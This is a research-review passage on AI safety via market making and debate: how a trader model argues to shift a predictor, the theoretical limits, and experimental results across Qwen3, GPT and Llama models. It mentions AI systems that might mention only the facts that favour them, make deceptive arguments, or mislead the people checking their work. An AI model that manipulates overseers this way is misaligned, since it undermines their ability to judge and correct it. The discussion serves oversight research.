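There is little direct evidence of how well people resist a persuasive AI while they deliberate. The closest evidence here is from *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges who could see the output of an AI that was usually but not always right, and found that it is difficult to give such judges meaningful help. A panel with a capable assistant would nearly always be in the same position as these judges.

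### Market making as a defence

Hubinger's 2020 proposal, "AI safety via market making", tries to put persuasion to good use by training two models together. One, the predictor, predicts what a person will eventually conclude, and the other, the trader, writes whatever argument would move that prediction the most. The predictor then revises its prediction and the trader writes again. After a set number of rounds, the person reads all the arguments and gives a final answer, which becomes the predictor's training target. After training, the developers discard the trader and keep the predictor.

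The idea comes from a market in which traders can influence the verdict. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a person approves costs 50 cents, and a trader has an argument that would raise the chance of approval to 80%. The trader can buy the contract, publish the argument and expect to make 30 cents. If the price no longer moves, presumably nobody has such an argument left. A stable price is then an estimate of what the person would think after hearing everything that could change their mind, which is close to reflective approval.

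In theory, market making keeps misleading arguments from working for long. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which one fact raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and a second fact lowers it to 20%. An AI rewarded for its immediate effect on the estimate will mention only the first fact. In market making, another trader can profit by mentioning the second.

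The method can be extended beyond yes-or-no questions. After each contribution, the person notes which action she would take. Once she has heard everything, she judges how much each contribution improved her choice and rewards it accordingly. The best first contribution is then one that nobody can earn a reward by rebutting.

That isn't always the truth. Suppose a correct claim has a cheap rebuttal, and answering the rebuttal decisively would cost 100 times as much as the decision is worth. The AI won't make the claim, because it can't afford to defend it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't yet. For the hospitals, this would mean the scheme works well on disputes that a few documents can settle and badly on those that need a clinical trial.

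The training may also never settle. Once the predictor gives the right answer every time, the trader earns nothing, so it has a reason to vary its arguments unpredictably. The person also still has to take in all the arguments, however many there are.

Experiments so far have tested only parts of the proposal. Holmes built a small version without the training step in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024). Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tried it with 16 language models in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), using five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. A model gave its answer as a probability, a second copy of the same model argued for a change, and the first copy answered again. The two copies repeated this until the first had given ten answers, or until its last three were within 20 percentage points of one another.

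| Family of models | Average gain on factual questions | Average gain on everyday dilemmas | Average gain on questions of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (7 models) | 6.1 points | 6.1 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 5.0 points | 1.1 points | −0.9 points |

On average, the final answers were more accurate than the first ones, but they were less accurate in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Middle-sized models improved the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't make much use of the arguments and that the largest had less room to improve.

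This is weak evidence for market making as a way to train AI. Nobody trained the models, no person judged the arguments, and the baseline was a single first answer, so some of the gain may simply come from letting a model think again. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, though they acknowledge that a trader told to move the prediction as far as possible might make deceptive arguments. Market making is supposed to reduce the danger of the deliberators being persuaded, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

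Debate, a better-studied method, has two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but all four did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

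Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks people could examine their own reasoning in enough detail to remove errors faster than they introduce new ones, much as engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts. This is harder if an AI can mislead the people doing the checking. Better prediction doesn't help, because an AI that predicts the panel's verdicts more accurately can more reliably find purchases that the panel would be wrong to approve.
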